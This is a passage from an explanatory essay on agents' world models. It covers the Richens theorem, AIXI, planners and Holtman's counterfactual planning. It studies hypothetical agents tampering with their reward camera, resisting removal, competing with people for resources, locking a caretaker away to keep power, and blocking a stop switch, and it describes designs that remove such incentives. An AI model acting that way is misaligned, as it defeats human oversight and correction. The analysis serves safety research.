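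These models can represent far more than a few hand-written fluents. But they don't contain a readable list of preconditions and effects, and they have no guarantee like the one Juba and colleagues proved.

### Do agents without a model contain one anyway?

Many agents have no component that predicts the next state. Training adjusts them to choose good actions directly, an approach called *model-free* learning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if such an agent is good enough at enough different goals, someone could reconstruct a model of its environment just by asking it what it would do. The theorem assumes that

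- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other
- the agent observes the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always responds to the same history and goal with the same action
- the agent accepts goals made up of as many as n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences
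- for each of these goals, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy

Richens and colleagues call n the *depth* of the goals. Let P be the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate reconstructed from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the slipping gripper, where *pick* succeeds with probability 0.8, the formula guarantees the following:

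| Maximum depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but its choices still reveal a lot about the gripper if the goals are long enough. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action breaks something once in a thousand times, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 could be wrong about that probability by almost five times its true value. So it could meet the theorem's standard without knowing that the accident can happen.

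The reconstruction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot must try to pick up a parcel ten times, putting it down after each success. It can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. The two options require different first actions, so the first action shows which one it has chosen.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
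| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 8 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | at most 9 |

An optimal agent switches at r = 8. An observer who doesn't know the success rate can conclude from this that it lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred attempts, the same method narrows the range to 0.794–0.804. An agent with δ > 0 may switch a little too early or too late, which widens the range. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small set of such bets, not at every goal of depth n.

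Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and the error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm. The agents were neural networks that estimated the total future reward of each action, and the experimenters extracted models of the arm's motion from those estimates. Agents that performed better tended to contain more accurate models. The experimenters could also use the extracted models to train policies for goals the agents had never seen.

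### What the theorem leaves open

Planning for a single step requires no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach with its next action while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. If the goal is to be holding p1 after one step, the robot should try to pick it up whether that works 80% of the time or 30%, so it needs to know only which action is best.

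Even for longer goals, the theorem is about what someone could work out from the policy. It doesn't imply that the agent plans with a model, since a table listing the right first action for every goal would also meet the conditions.

The theorem also applies only to states that someone has listed in advance. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it excludes environments with irreversible changes, such as breaking a vase.

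Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same procedure then returns the agent's model instead of the true one. This applies to a planner with a supplied model. If p2 is bolted to the floor, the parcel planner will still bet as if *pick* succeeded 80% of the time, and the reconstruction will give about 0.8 when the true value is 0. To do well in the real world, the planner needs an accurate model, whoever wrote it.

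An agent that pursues only one goal can need much less information than a complete model contains. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider someone who treats all possible transition probabilities in an environment with n states and m actions as equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal for one reward function gives this person exactly n · log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For the parcel problem, with 16 states and ten actions, that is about 53 bits, while a complete model would have to specify 2,400 independent probabilities. The result covers only deterministic policies without memory.

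### Randomness, hidden states and uneven competence

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent that sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. For agents that choose at random, the result requires δ below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin can reach at least half the best success rate on every bet without knowing anything. The paper also gives simpler bets for deterministic agents, such as a choice between one failed pick and r successful picks in a row. For the 0.8 gripper, seven successes in a row are slightly more likely than a single failure, and eight are less likely. An optimal agent therefore bets on the successes when r is seven and on the failure when r is eight, which shows that the success rate is between about 0.80 and 0.81.

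Cifuentes's result holds even if the agent's sensors always show the same thing. The goals refer to the real states, and there is no time limit, so the agent can choose its first action and then move at random until it has made enough attempts. It may achieve the goal without finding out that it has. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and that it might fail if slow agents were penalized. Designers usually care about both real outcomes and speed, so this version is less relevant to practical robots than its title suggests.

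Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent must remember about hidden states if it does well on average, rather than on every goal. In the earlier corridor example, the robot's sensor reads "A" or "B". The corridor looks the same after either reading, but the best bet on where the parcel is may differ. A robot with the same memory in both cases must sometimes bet wrong in at least one of them. Nayebi uses this to derive a lower bound on the errors of any agent that confuses such histories.

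In general, the agent's bets still don't reveal the hidden dynamics. A robot that is 60% sure the parcel is in room B will make the same even-odds bet as one that is 90% sure. To recover the probability, someone must also offer lotteries with known odds and see when the robot prefers them. Nayebi stresses that such results apply only to what the tasks test, so they don't show that an agent must represent a difference that never affects its success.

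Real agents are better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents with deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. If such an agent is not optimal, no single failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth, because small disadvantages compound over a long goal. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete each step is about 150 times less likely to complete 500 steps.

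They therefore check one transition at a time. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

(1 / (2(n + 1))) · (1 / (1 − 2δ)) + (δ / (1 − 2δ)) · P(1 − P)

With P = 0.8, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 0.014, while Richens and colleagues' formula gives about 0.058. A designer could use such a check for the few steps that a task depends on, such as logging in to a website. However, Lu and colleagues' algorithm takes the true probability as an input and tests whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so someone has to measure that probability first.

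### AIXI

Every learner so far has had a limited set of candidate models. Marcus Hutter removed this limit with AIXI, an agent he introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Its candidate models are all the programs that take its actions as input and output observations and rewards. A program q of ℓ(q) bits has a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

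AIXI discards every program whose output differs from what it has received. It chooses its action at step k by looking ahead to a final step m:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each *max* stands for one of AIXI's future actions, and each plain sum for the observations and rewards that may follow. The last sum is over the programs that reproduce everything AIXI has received so far and the possible future being considered. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the programs that still fit the data. The formula alternates between choosing and averaging, as the Bellman equation does, but uses every computable model instead of one.

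Some of AIXI's programs already describe a room in which p2 is bolted to the floor, and their weights start above zero, so nobody has to supply that possibility. After enough failed picks, these programs outweigh the ones in which the gripper has failed by chance. The same is true of string, vases and third rooms, as long as they affect AIXI's observations or rewards at some point.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out in general which other programs fit the data. Practical versions have to limit the candidates again. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes a version that predicts each bit of input from the bits just before it. It learned a simplified Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. The weights also depend on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015)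 shows that a bad choice of language can keep AIXI from ever exploring, because it expects terrible results from any new action. AIXI's candidates also don't include a program that describes AIXI itself, since none exists.

### Learning the goal from reward

Designers give a classical planner its goal, but AIXI and MuZero have to learn from rewards what their designers want. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that this could be disastrous if the agent is capable enough.

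They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced:

- the reward is the number on the box
- the reward is the number that the camera sees

The designers want the agent to act on the first hypothesis. To find out which hypothesis is right, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Because the reward comes from the camera, it rises to 1, which refutes the first hypothesis.

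Such a test might be attractive even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. If the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, it loses 0.6. If the hypothesis is right, it gains 0.4 on each later step, or about 400 in total. The expected gain is 1% of 400, or 4, which is more than the 0.6 it loses.

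Once the agent knows that the camera matters, its best plan is to make sure that the camera keeps seeing a 1. People might remove the paper, so the agent would try to prevent that. However safe the camera already is, more energy and more defences could make it slightly safer, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would eventually compete with people for the resources they need to live. The argument has six assumptions:

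1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. If its range of actions is wide enough, some way to take control of the reward probably exists, unless there are theoretical reasons why it can't.
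6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents at a game that it is possible to win.

Cohen and colleagues accept that most of these assumptions are disputable and that designers might be able to avoid some of them, for example by physically isolating the agent. The third seems especially uncertain for neural networks, because nobody can yet predict which of two equally accurate hypotheses a network will learn.

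Alex Turner's more basic objection, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), is that training with rewards need not produce an agent that wants rewards. In most reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for delivering parcels may come to care about deliveries rather than rewards. If it never covers the camera during training, no reward strengthens that behaviour, and a robot that cares about deliveries would have no motive to try it.

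Cohen and colleagues' definition of an advanced agent suggests a reply. They define it as an agent that is effective at achieving high expected utility in a wide variety of environments, and in their setting the utility is the reward. An agent that passes up a large, easily available reward is not advanced in this sense, and further training would favour one that takes it. But the argument then applies only to agents that are very good at getting reward, and whether ordinary training will produce them is a separate, empirical question.

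The answer may also depend on the agent's design. Turner's objection is strongest for a model-free agent, which may not predict reward. MuZero explicitly adds up predicted rewards when it searches, so it would cover the camera if its model correctly predicted the result. It could learn that prediction only from training data that contains information about cameras. The argument doesn't apply to the parcel planner, because the planner doesn't form hypotheses about where its goal comes from, and F contains no fluent for a camera.

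## Can a planner have beliefs about anything outside its model?

The parcel planner would never cover a camera to get more reward, because its model has no fluent for a camera. The same reasoning applies to any fact that a supplied model leaves out:

1. A fixed planner computes its plan from the model, the starting state and the goal. In symbols, plan = f(M, I, G), where f is the planner's program.
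2. Take two worlds that differ in some fact X that the model can't express, and suppose that the planner receives the same M, I and G in both.
3. A function gives the same output for the same inputs, so the planner returns the same plan in both worlds.
4. The planner therefore did not choose its plan because of X.

For example, two buildings might be identical except that one has a vase in the doorway. If the designers supply the same parcel model for both, the planner returns the same eight steps. It can't have chosen those steps in order to break or spare the vase.

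The plan can still have effects outside the model. In one of the buildings, the robot breaks a vase. If the shortest route to a shed crosses a flower bed, the robot will trample the flowers on every trip. But if a gardener moves the flowers, the robot will keep to its old route, whereas an agent that wanted to trample flowers would follow them.

Something outside a planner's model can still affect its plan by changing its inputs. Suppose a building has two doors, and beside one of them is a vase that isn't in the robot's model. A designer who knows about the vase might add a cost for using that door. The robot then takes the other door because of the vase, but only the designer knows why. If someone removes the vase, the robot will keep avoiding the door until the designer changes the cost.

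When a planner has a time limit, its plan can also depend on how fast its computer runs. On a hot day, the processor may slow down to avoid overheating, so the planner may examine fewer states in thirty minutes and return a longer plan. The weather has then affected the plan, but nothing in the planner represents the weather.

### Where a belief could be stored

People can hold beliefs that no fact would change. Someone who is convinced that every doorway contains a vase will step carefully in both buildings, so behaving the same way in both doesn't prove that an agent has no beliefs about vases. The argument also needs the premise that the planner has nowhere to store such a belief.

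A classical planner cannot have beliefs about anything outside its model. If the model leaves out a vase, then the model M, the initial state I and the goal G contain no symbol for it. The program f only contains rules for applying actions and ordering a queue, and it would work equally well on a model of lifts or chemical reactions. We can check this by replacing every name in the model with a meaningless code, so that *robot-at(A)* becomes *x17*. The planner will return the same plan in the new code, except that it may break ties between equally good plans differently.

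The planner acts as if the doorway were empty, but it also acts as if the doorway contained a vase that nobody cared about. Nothing inside the planner supports one description over the other, so it seems more accurate to say that it has no belief either way than that it implicitly believes the doorway is empty.

The bolted parcel is a harder case. The model specifies that *pick* works whenever its preconditions hold, which is false of p2. A person who accepted this could infer that nothing is holding p2 down. The planner can't infer this because it can't express it, but it still has a false belief about picking up p2. Leaving something out of the model can therefore make the planner's beliefs about the things in it false.

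### A stolen parcel

Facts outside the model can affect what the robot's sensors report, which might seem to undermine the argument. Suppose the model treats a parcel as equally likely to be in room A or room B and includes no other possibility. Each room has a sensor that reports whether the parcel is there. Each sensor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In fact, someone has stolen the parcel. The table shows how likely each pair of reports is.

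| Reports | Parcel in A | Parcel in B | Parcel stolen (not in the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in A, absent in B | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Absent in A, present in B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Absent in both | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Present in both | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Both sensors report that the parcel is absent. In the model, one of them must be wrong, and it could equally well be either. The new belief that the parcel is in room A is

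0.5 × 0.09 / (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.5

The belief stays at 0.5 for each room however often this happens. Only the probability of the data changes, and each pair of readings multiplies it by 0.09. After ten pairs it is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the update divides by this number, so its size doesn't affect the belief.

If the robot is in the middle of the corridor from the earlier example, ten moves from either room, and each pair of readings counts as one move, the best policy at a belief of 0.5 is to take another pair. The robot will keep doing this as long as both sensors report nothing, and it will always expect to reach the parcel in about 11.5 more moves. For each pair, there is an 18% chance that one of the sensors makes a mistake, so this will eventually happen. The robot will then be 99% sure that the parcel is in a room that is actually empty, and it will set off for that room.

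Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it only multiplies probabilities that hypotheses already have, and theft has none. If the designers had included theft with a probability of one in a million, each pair of "absent" reports would have multiplied its odds against the two rooms by nine, and seven pairs would have raised its probability to 83%.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the agent assigns a probability above zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists problems that can arise without it: probabilities may not match frequencies, estimates of hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

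Suppose there is no parcel, and the single corridor sensor, which always indicates one of the two rooms, picks a room at random. Each reading multiplies the odds by nine in favour of the room indicated. After a hundred readings, one room will be about eight readings ahead on average, and a lead of eight gives odds of 43 million to one. The robot will typically be almost certain of one room, but if it keeps taking readings, its belief will repeatedly switch between the two.

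Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian learner's predictions can still never be much worse in total than those of its best hypothesis. This guarantee doesn't help much with the stolen parcel, because both hypotheses give "absent in both" a probability of only 0.09.

Designers can use the low probability of the data by having a separate program record it and call a person when the readings become too unlikely. They could also add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is going on", that gives each of the four pairs of reports a probability of 0.25. If the catch-all's own probability starts at 1%, it reaches 63% after five pairs of "absent" reports. The robot would then believe that its own model is probably wrong. But it couldn't plan to recover the parcel from a thief, because the catch-all doesn't specify what any action would do.

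### Planners that learn or come from training

The argument requires the model to stay fixed, so it does not cover agents that repair their models, such as HYDRA's. These agents still cannot represent anything outside the models in their hypothesis class. This limit is severe for an agent that can only adjust the numbers in its model, but it hardly matters for AIXI.

The argument also assumes that the program f contains no information about the world. A trained neural network may not meet this condition, which matters most for language models. With fixed weights and no randomness, a network still gives the same output for the same inputs, but its weights can store facts that the inputs leave out. AlphaZero's weights come only from games it played under the supplied rules, so they contain information only about chess. A network trained on descriptions of houses might associate doorways with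 vases, so renaming the fluents could change its plan.

Finally, people may choose a planner by how well it performs in the real world. The parcel problem has two shortest plans, one that fetches p1 first and one that fetches p2 first. Suppose a vase is leaning on p1 and would fall if the robot took p1 first, but carrying p2 away first would make room to set the vase upright. If the designers try versions of the planner with different tie-breaking rules and keep the one that does the least damage, they will get one that fetches p2 first. It does so because of the vase, even though the designers never need to describe a vase, in the model or anywhere else.

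### Circuits that used more than their designers modelled

Two experiments with electronic circuits show how far this kind of selection can go. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a chip with 64 × 64 reconfigurable cells, each able to act as a simple logic gate, and limited the circuit to a 10 × 10 corner. The circuit had no clock and no external components for measuring time. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task was impossible.

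An evolutionary algorithm began with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each configuration into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of two different tones, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The configurations with the clearest difference in voltage between the two tones had the most offspring, which included some random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

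Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to find out which cells mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. One cell's output led nowhere, but holding it constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

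Chip designers normally treat the cells as logic gates that are either on or off, and they follow rules that keep this description accurate. The evolutionary algorithm did not follow these rules, so it could use physical properties of the transistors that the description leaves out. As a result, the circuit depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that occurred during the experiment, but not when Thompson heated or cooled the chip beyond that range. In a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took 100 more generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

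In the second experiment, circuits picked up signals from outside. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempts to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. An oscillator normally uses a capacitor for timing, but Layzell provided only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so he also gave circuits credit for a strong output signal, even if it was just noise.

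Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds the equipment measured them. Other circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that measured them, and some stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

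Bird and Layzell argue that evolution in a simulator could not have produced the radio. The simulator's programmer has to specify which stimuli exist and how each affects a circuit, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. Layzell's simulation included all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuits, but the simulated oscillators didn't oscillate. *Metasensor* (2024) notes that in research on evolving robot sensors, the sensors still mostly come from a library supplied by the designer. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, evolved hardware also appears not to have found mainstream use.

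Both algorithms tested circuits in the laboratory. A classical planner instead compares plans by applying γ to sets of fluents, so radio waves in the building have no effect on which plan looks shortest. The planner's choice could depend on radio waves only if someone ran its plans in the building and used the results to change the planner or its model. A search can, however, exploit simulator bugs without any contact with the real world.

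The radio circuit responded to computers in the room, but it would be odd to say that it had beliefs about them, because it had no model of what a computer is and couldn't have worked out what to do if someone switched one off. A system can depend on a fact that nobody modelled without having a belief about it. This distinction offers little reassurance to people who want to predict what a system will do, since reading the description Layzell had supplied would not have revealed the radio. He discovered it by examining circuits that had scored well.

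### A learner that has only seen chess

A learning agent with a large hypothesis class could in principle come to believe in a world outside its game. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a capable agent would test whether its reward came from the world or from the camera observing it. They assumed that the agent has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that an agent that has only ever seen chess boards and played chess would probably have such a bias. Describing a world that is just a chess board, where reward comes from winning, takes much less information than describing Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell in that computer that supplies the reward.

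AIXI's weights, which halve with every extra bit of program, show how strong this bias could be. Suppose the Earth hypothesis takes d more bits than the chess hypothesis. Both predict everything the agent has seen, so experience leaves the Earth hypothesis 2ᵈ times less likely. In the earlier camera example, the test lost 0.6 and could gain 400 over 1,000 steps. It was worth running only if its probability of success was above 0.15%, which corresponds to d below about 9.4 bits. If the agent had a billion steps left, the limit would rise to about 29 bits. Each doubling of the remaining time allows only one more bit, and a description of Earth with a working computer on it would presumably need far more than 29.

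One reply is that an enormous world can still have a short description, and AIXI counts a program's length, not its running time. The laws of physics might fit into a short program, and the rules of chess would not have to be stated separately if the simulated Earth produced a computer that follows them. The program would still have to identify one memory cell in that universe, and nobody has measured either length. This reply is weaker for an agent with limited computing power, which could easily run the rules of chess but could never simulate a planet in detail.

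Another reply is that chess data may contain traces of the outside world. An agent that plays against people can observe that they blunder more at the end of long games and copy fashionable openings. The existence of human players explains these patterns better than the rules of chess do. The bias is therefore strongest for a learner like AlphaZero, which played only against itself. Even its data could contain traces of the outside world if hardware faults or other accidents affected the games in ways the rules don't predict.

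Cohen does not expect the exception to cover many advanced agents. Most useful work involves the real world. Systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do valuable work within a small formal problem, but only because people noticed that solving it would be useful. He thinks a very advanced agent could find such problems itself, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one. He also expects many agents to start from an already trained world model. Finally, he expects dogmatic agents, which dismiss reasonable hypotheses without evidence, to be less competent in general.

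Cohen quantifies this view with deliberately optimistic estimates, based on his personal judgment rather than measurements. Among very advanced agents that people build without trying to avoid his paper's assumptions, he gives a 25% chance that at least 35% have the helpful bias, and a 3% chance that at least 90% do.

### Model M and Model N

A related argument covers systems that learn a great deal about Earth. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*, argue that an algorithm trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. One of the arguments they reject comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). In their restatement, it runs as follows:

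1. To imitate people, a system must predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about.
3. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity.
5. The part of the system that directs its attention will realise this and take control.

Cohen and Hutter call this part the *subagent*. They reply that the subagent would need a model of what its own actions do, and they compare two candidates:

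- In *Model N*, the subagent's actions affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. Nothing after that computation matters.
- In *Model M*, the subagent's actions change the state of a computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world.

Both models can include detailed knowledge of people, which the subagent needs to predict them. The models differ only in what the subagent's actions can change. Computers are built to keep a calculation from affecting anything else until it produces an output, so the subagent has never seen its actions affect anything else before then. Model N therefore fits everything the subagent has experienced. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model N is also much simpler, so the subagent would not take Model M seriously.

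A calculation might still affect the outside world in an unintended way, for example through electrical interference. But the first time, the subagent would have to do this without any evidence that it was possible. If it accepts Model N, it has no reason to look for such a channel.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires more than a good model of Earth, even though such a model already includes the computer on which the subagent runs. A model for choosing actions must also specify what would happen if the subagent did something it will not in fact do, and a description of Earth includes only its actual actions. Model M therefore needs an added rule for how each possible action would change the state of that particular computer.

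But this rule might not be very long. If the subagent already knows of ten billion computers, picking out one of them takes about 33 bits, and picking out one place in a memory of a trillion bits takes about 40 more. Model M therefore needs roughly 73 extra bits at least, plus the rule for changing the memory. This makes Model M extremely unlikely at first, but 73 observations to which it gives twice the probability that Model N does would make up for those 73 bits. For the chess-only learner, Model M might also need extra bits to describe Earth. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that the subagent never sees its actions affect anything outside.

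That claim is harder to defend if people use the system's predictions and their reactions become new training data. Model N leaves out this loop, and Cohen and Hutter would say that the subagent can ignore it because its goal is to get the current prediction right. This is a good answer for a system that learns from each prediction separately, but it doesn't apply to an agent trained to get reward over long periods, which Cohen and Hutter themselves consider dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes leading language models as agents trained with rewards but kept close to a purely predictive model, so the argument about pure imitation doesn't settle what those systems would do.

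Another objection is that a subagent might exploit a side channel without believing in Model M, just as Thompson's evolved circuit used electromagnetic coupling even though nothing directed the search toward it. But Thompson's algorithm selected circuits by their physical output, whereas ordinary training adjusts a network using numbers that the computer calculates. If the hardware works as specified, interference with a nearby radio doesn't change those numbers. The objection would therefore require a hardware fault that also improves the predictions.

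### Models that include the planner's own computer

A supplied model can include the planner's own computer, and the original argument then gives no protection. Suppose the designers of the parcel model add a fluent *powered* and make it a precondition of every action. They also specify that a caretaker cuts the power when the robot carries a parcel into room A, unless the robot has locked the caretaker's office. If *lock* is one of the actions, the shortest plan now has nine steps, including locking the office. The planner includes *lock* because, as with *pick*, it can't reach the goal without it.

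A planner can protect the computer it runs on without any notion that the computer is its own. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent needs to know what its possible actions would do, but doesn't need to identify itself with any part of the world. They think current planning algorithms have no such "theory of identity", and they see no theoretical limit on how well a planner could perform without one. But a planner can't protect the computer if its model lacks fluents and actions that connect the computer to the goal.

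Computing a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning program might work out which emails to send and which payments to make to get a factory built, but the plan is only a list in the computer's memory until another program sends the emails and makes the payments. The exception is a planner whose available actions are changes to that memory, because writing down the plan would already carry it out.

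### Agents outside their own model

The original parcel model has a fluent for the robot's location but none for the computer that chooses the robot's actions, so it treats the planner as if it stood outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind *dualistic*. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. If he is unsure which game he is playing, he can hold every possible game in his head. AIXI is a formal model of an agent like him.

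Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She can't even store an exact model of herself, since that would take up as much room as she does. Some of her predictions would also be wrong because she made them. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else.

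Even choosing is difficult to define for Emmy. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and already knows it will take the $5. It then gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, and the usual formula for how much it would get by taking the $10 divides by that probability. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by searching for proofs can end up taking the $5 for this kind of reason. A classical planner avoids the problem because actions are inputs to γ, so it can compute the result of any applicable action without first predicting which one it will choose.

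Cohen and Hutter think that every agent that compares actions needs a function that takes actions as inputs, so they do not think it is a mistake to draw a boundary between the agent and its environment. Demski and Garrabrant see the boundary as a gap in the theory, because no such boundary exists in the physical world. The two views are compatible for a planner with a supplied model, because the boundary is a workable way to choose actions but leaves out facts about the machine that chooses them.

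*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggests that if an agent discovered that the boundary between itself and its environment wasn't real, it would probably remain capable, as people did when they learned they were made of atoms. But it might start to treat "become a different type of agent" as one of its actions, and so lose properties that had made it safe. A fixed planner can't make this discovery, because its model contains no hypothesis about the boundary that evidence could support.

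Physically, though, the planner is in Emmy's position. Its computer draws power and gives off heat. A breadth-first search on the forty-parcel problem might run for months and drain the battery the robot needs for driving, even though every state it examined described a robot ready to move.

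## Can an agent be built that acts only on the model it is given?

The parcel planner acts only on its supplied model because it has no other information. It ignores the vase in the doorway, as well as bolts, string and thieves. A robot that has to cope with a real building will probably need to learn about it, and may then learn about things its designers would rather keep out of its plans, such as its own off switch.

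An agent could know about its off switch and still choose actions as if the switch didn't matter. Jurors face a similar task when a judge tells them to disregard evidence they have already heard, which is difficult for people. It is easier to arrange in a program, because designers can separate learning from choosing. One part of the program learns as much as it can, and another part chooses actions using an edited copy of what the first part learned.

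### Counterfactual planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes such agents with pairs of causal graphs, in which nodes stand for quantities and arrows show which quantities influence which others.

The *learning world* is the world the agent is in. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, called T. It records each state, action and next state, and a learning program uses the record to produce L, an estimate of T.

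The *planning world* exists only inside the agent's computer. It starts from the current real state, uses L to predict what each action would lead to, and has a reward R at every step. The best policy in this world, π\*, is the one with the highest expected discounted reward, as in any MDP. The whole agent repeats five steps:

1. Record what just happened.
2. Update L.
3. Build a planning world from L and the current state.
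4. Compute π\* in the planning world.
5. Carry out the action that π\* gives for the current state, in the real world.

An ordinary agent of this kind tries to make its planning world as accurate as possible. A *counterfactual planner* uses a planning world that its designers have deliberately made different from reality. It finds the best action in that false world and performs the same action in the real one. The planning algorithm needs no changes. Since a planner's output depends only on its inputs, nothing the designers have removed from the planning world can influence the choice, even if the learning program has detected it.

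### Removing one arrow

Suppose a robot works for five rounds and can deliver ten parcels in each. After the first round, there is a 50% chance that a caretaker will try to press a stop switch. If he succeeds, the robot's program outputs "do nothing" in all remaining rounds. The robot can spend the first round parked in front of the switch, so that he can't reach it. In an accurate model, parking affects the parcels through a chain of three arrows:

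parking → switch pressed → robot stops → parcels delivered

The designers now remove the arrow from "switch pressed" to "robot stops". The table shows how many parcels the planner expects to deliver.

| Planning world | Deliver in round 1 | Park in round 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 | 0 + 40 = 40 | Park |
| Arrow removed | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0 + 40 = 40 | Deliver |

With the arrow removed, the planner can still predict that the caretaker may press the switch, but the press has no consequences in the planner's model, so preventing it would lose ten parcels for no benefit. Because the model is false, the planner also expects 50 parcels to be delivered, while the robot will deliver 30 on average.

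Suppose the job lasts n rounds and the caretaker tries to press the switch with probability p. In the accurate model, parking is better whenever p(n − 1) > 1. If the job lasts 1,001 rounds, a probability of 0.2% is enough. In the model without the arrow, delivering is better by ten parcels for every p and n, so a longer job doesn't give the agent more reason to park.

Holtman's *safety interlock* agent works in this way. It stops when someone presses a button, a set time has passed, or the total reward it expects in the planning world exceeds a set limit. The reward limit guards against the agent suddenly becoming much more powerful, since a powerful agent expects to achieve more. None of the three conditions exists in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to avoid triggering them.

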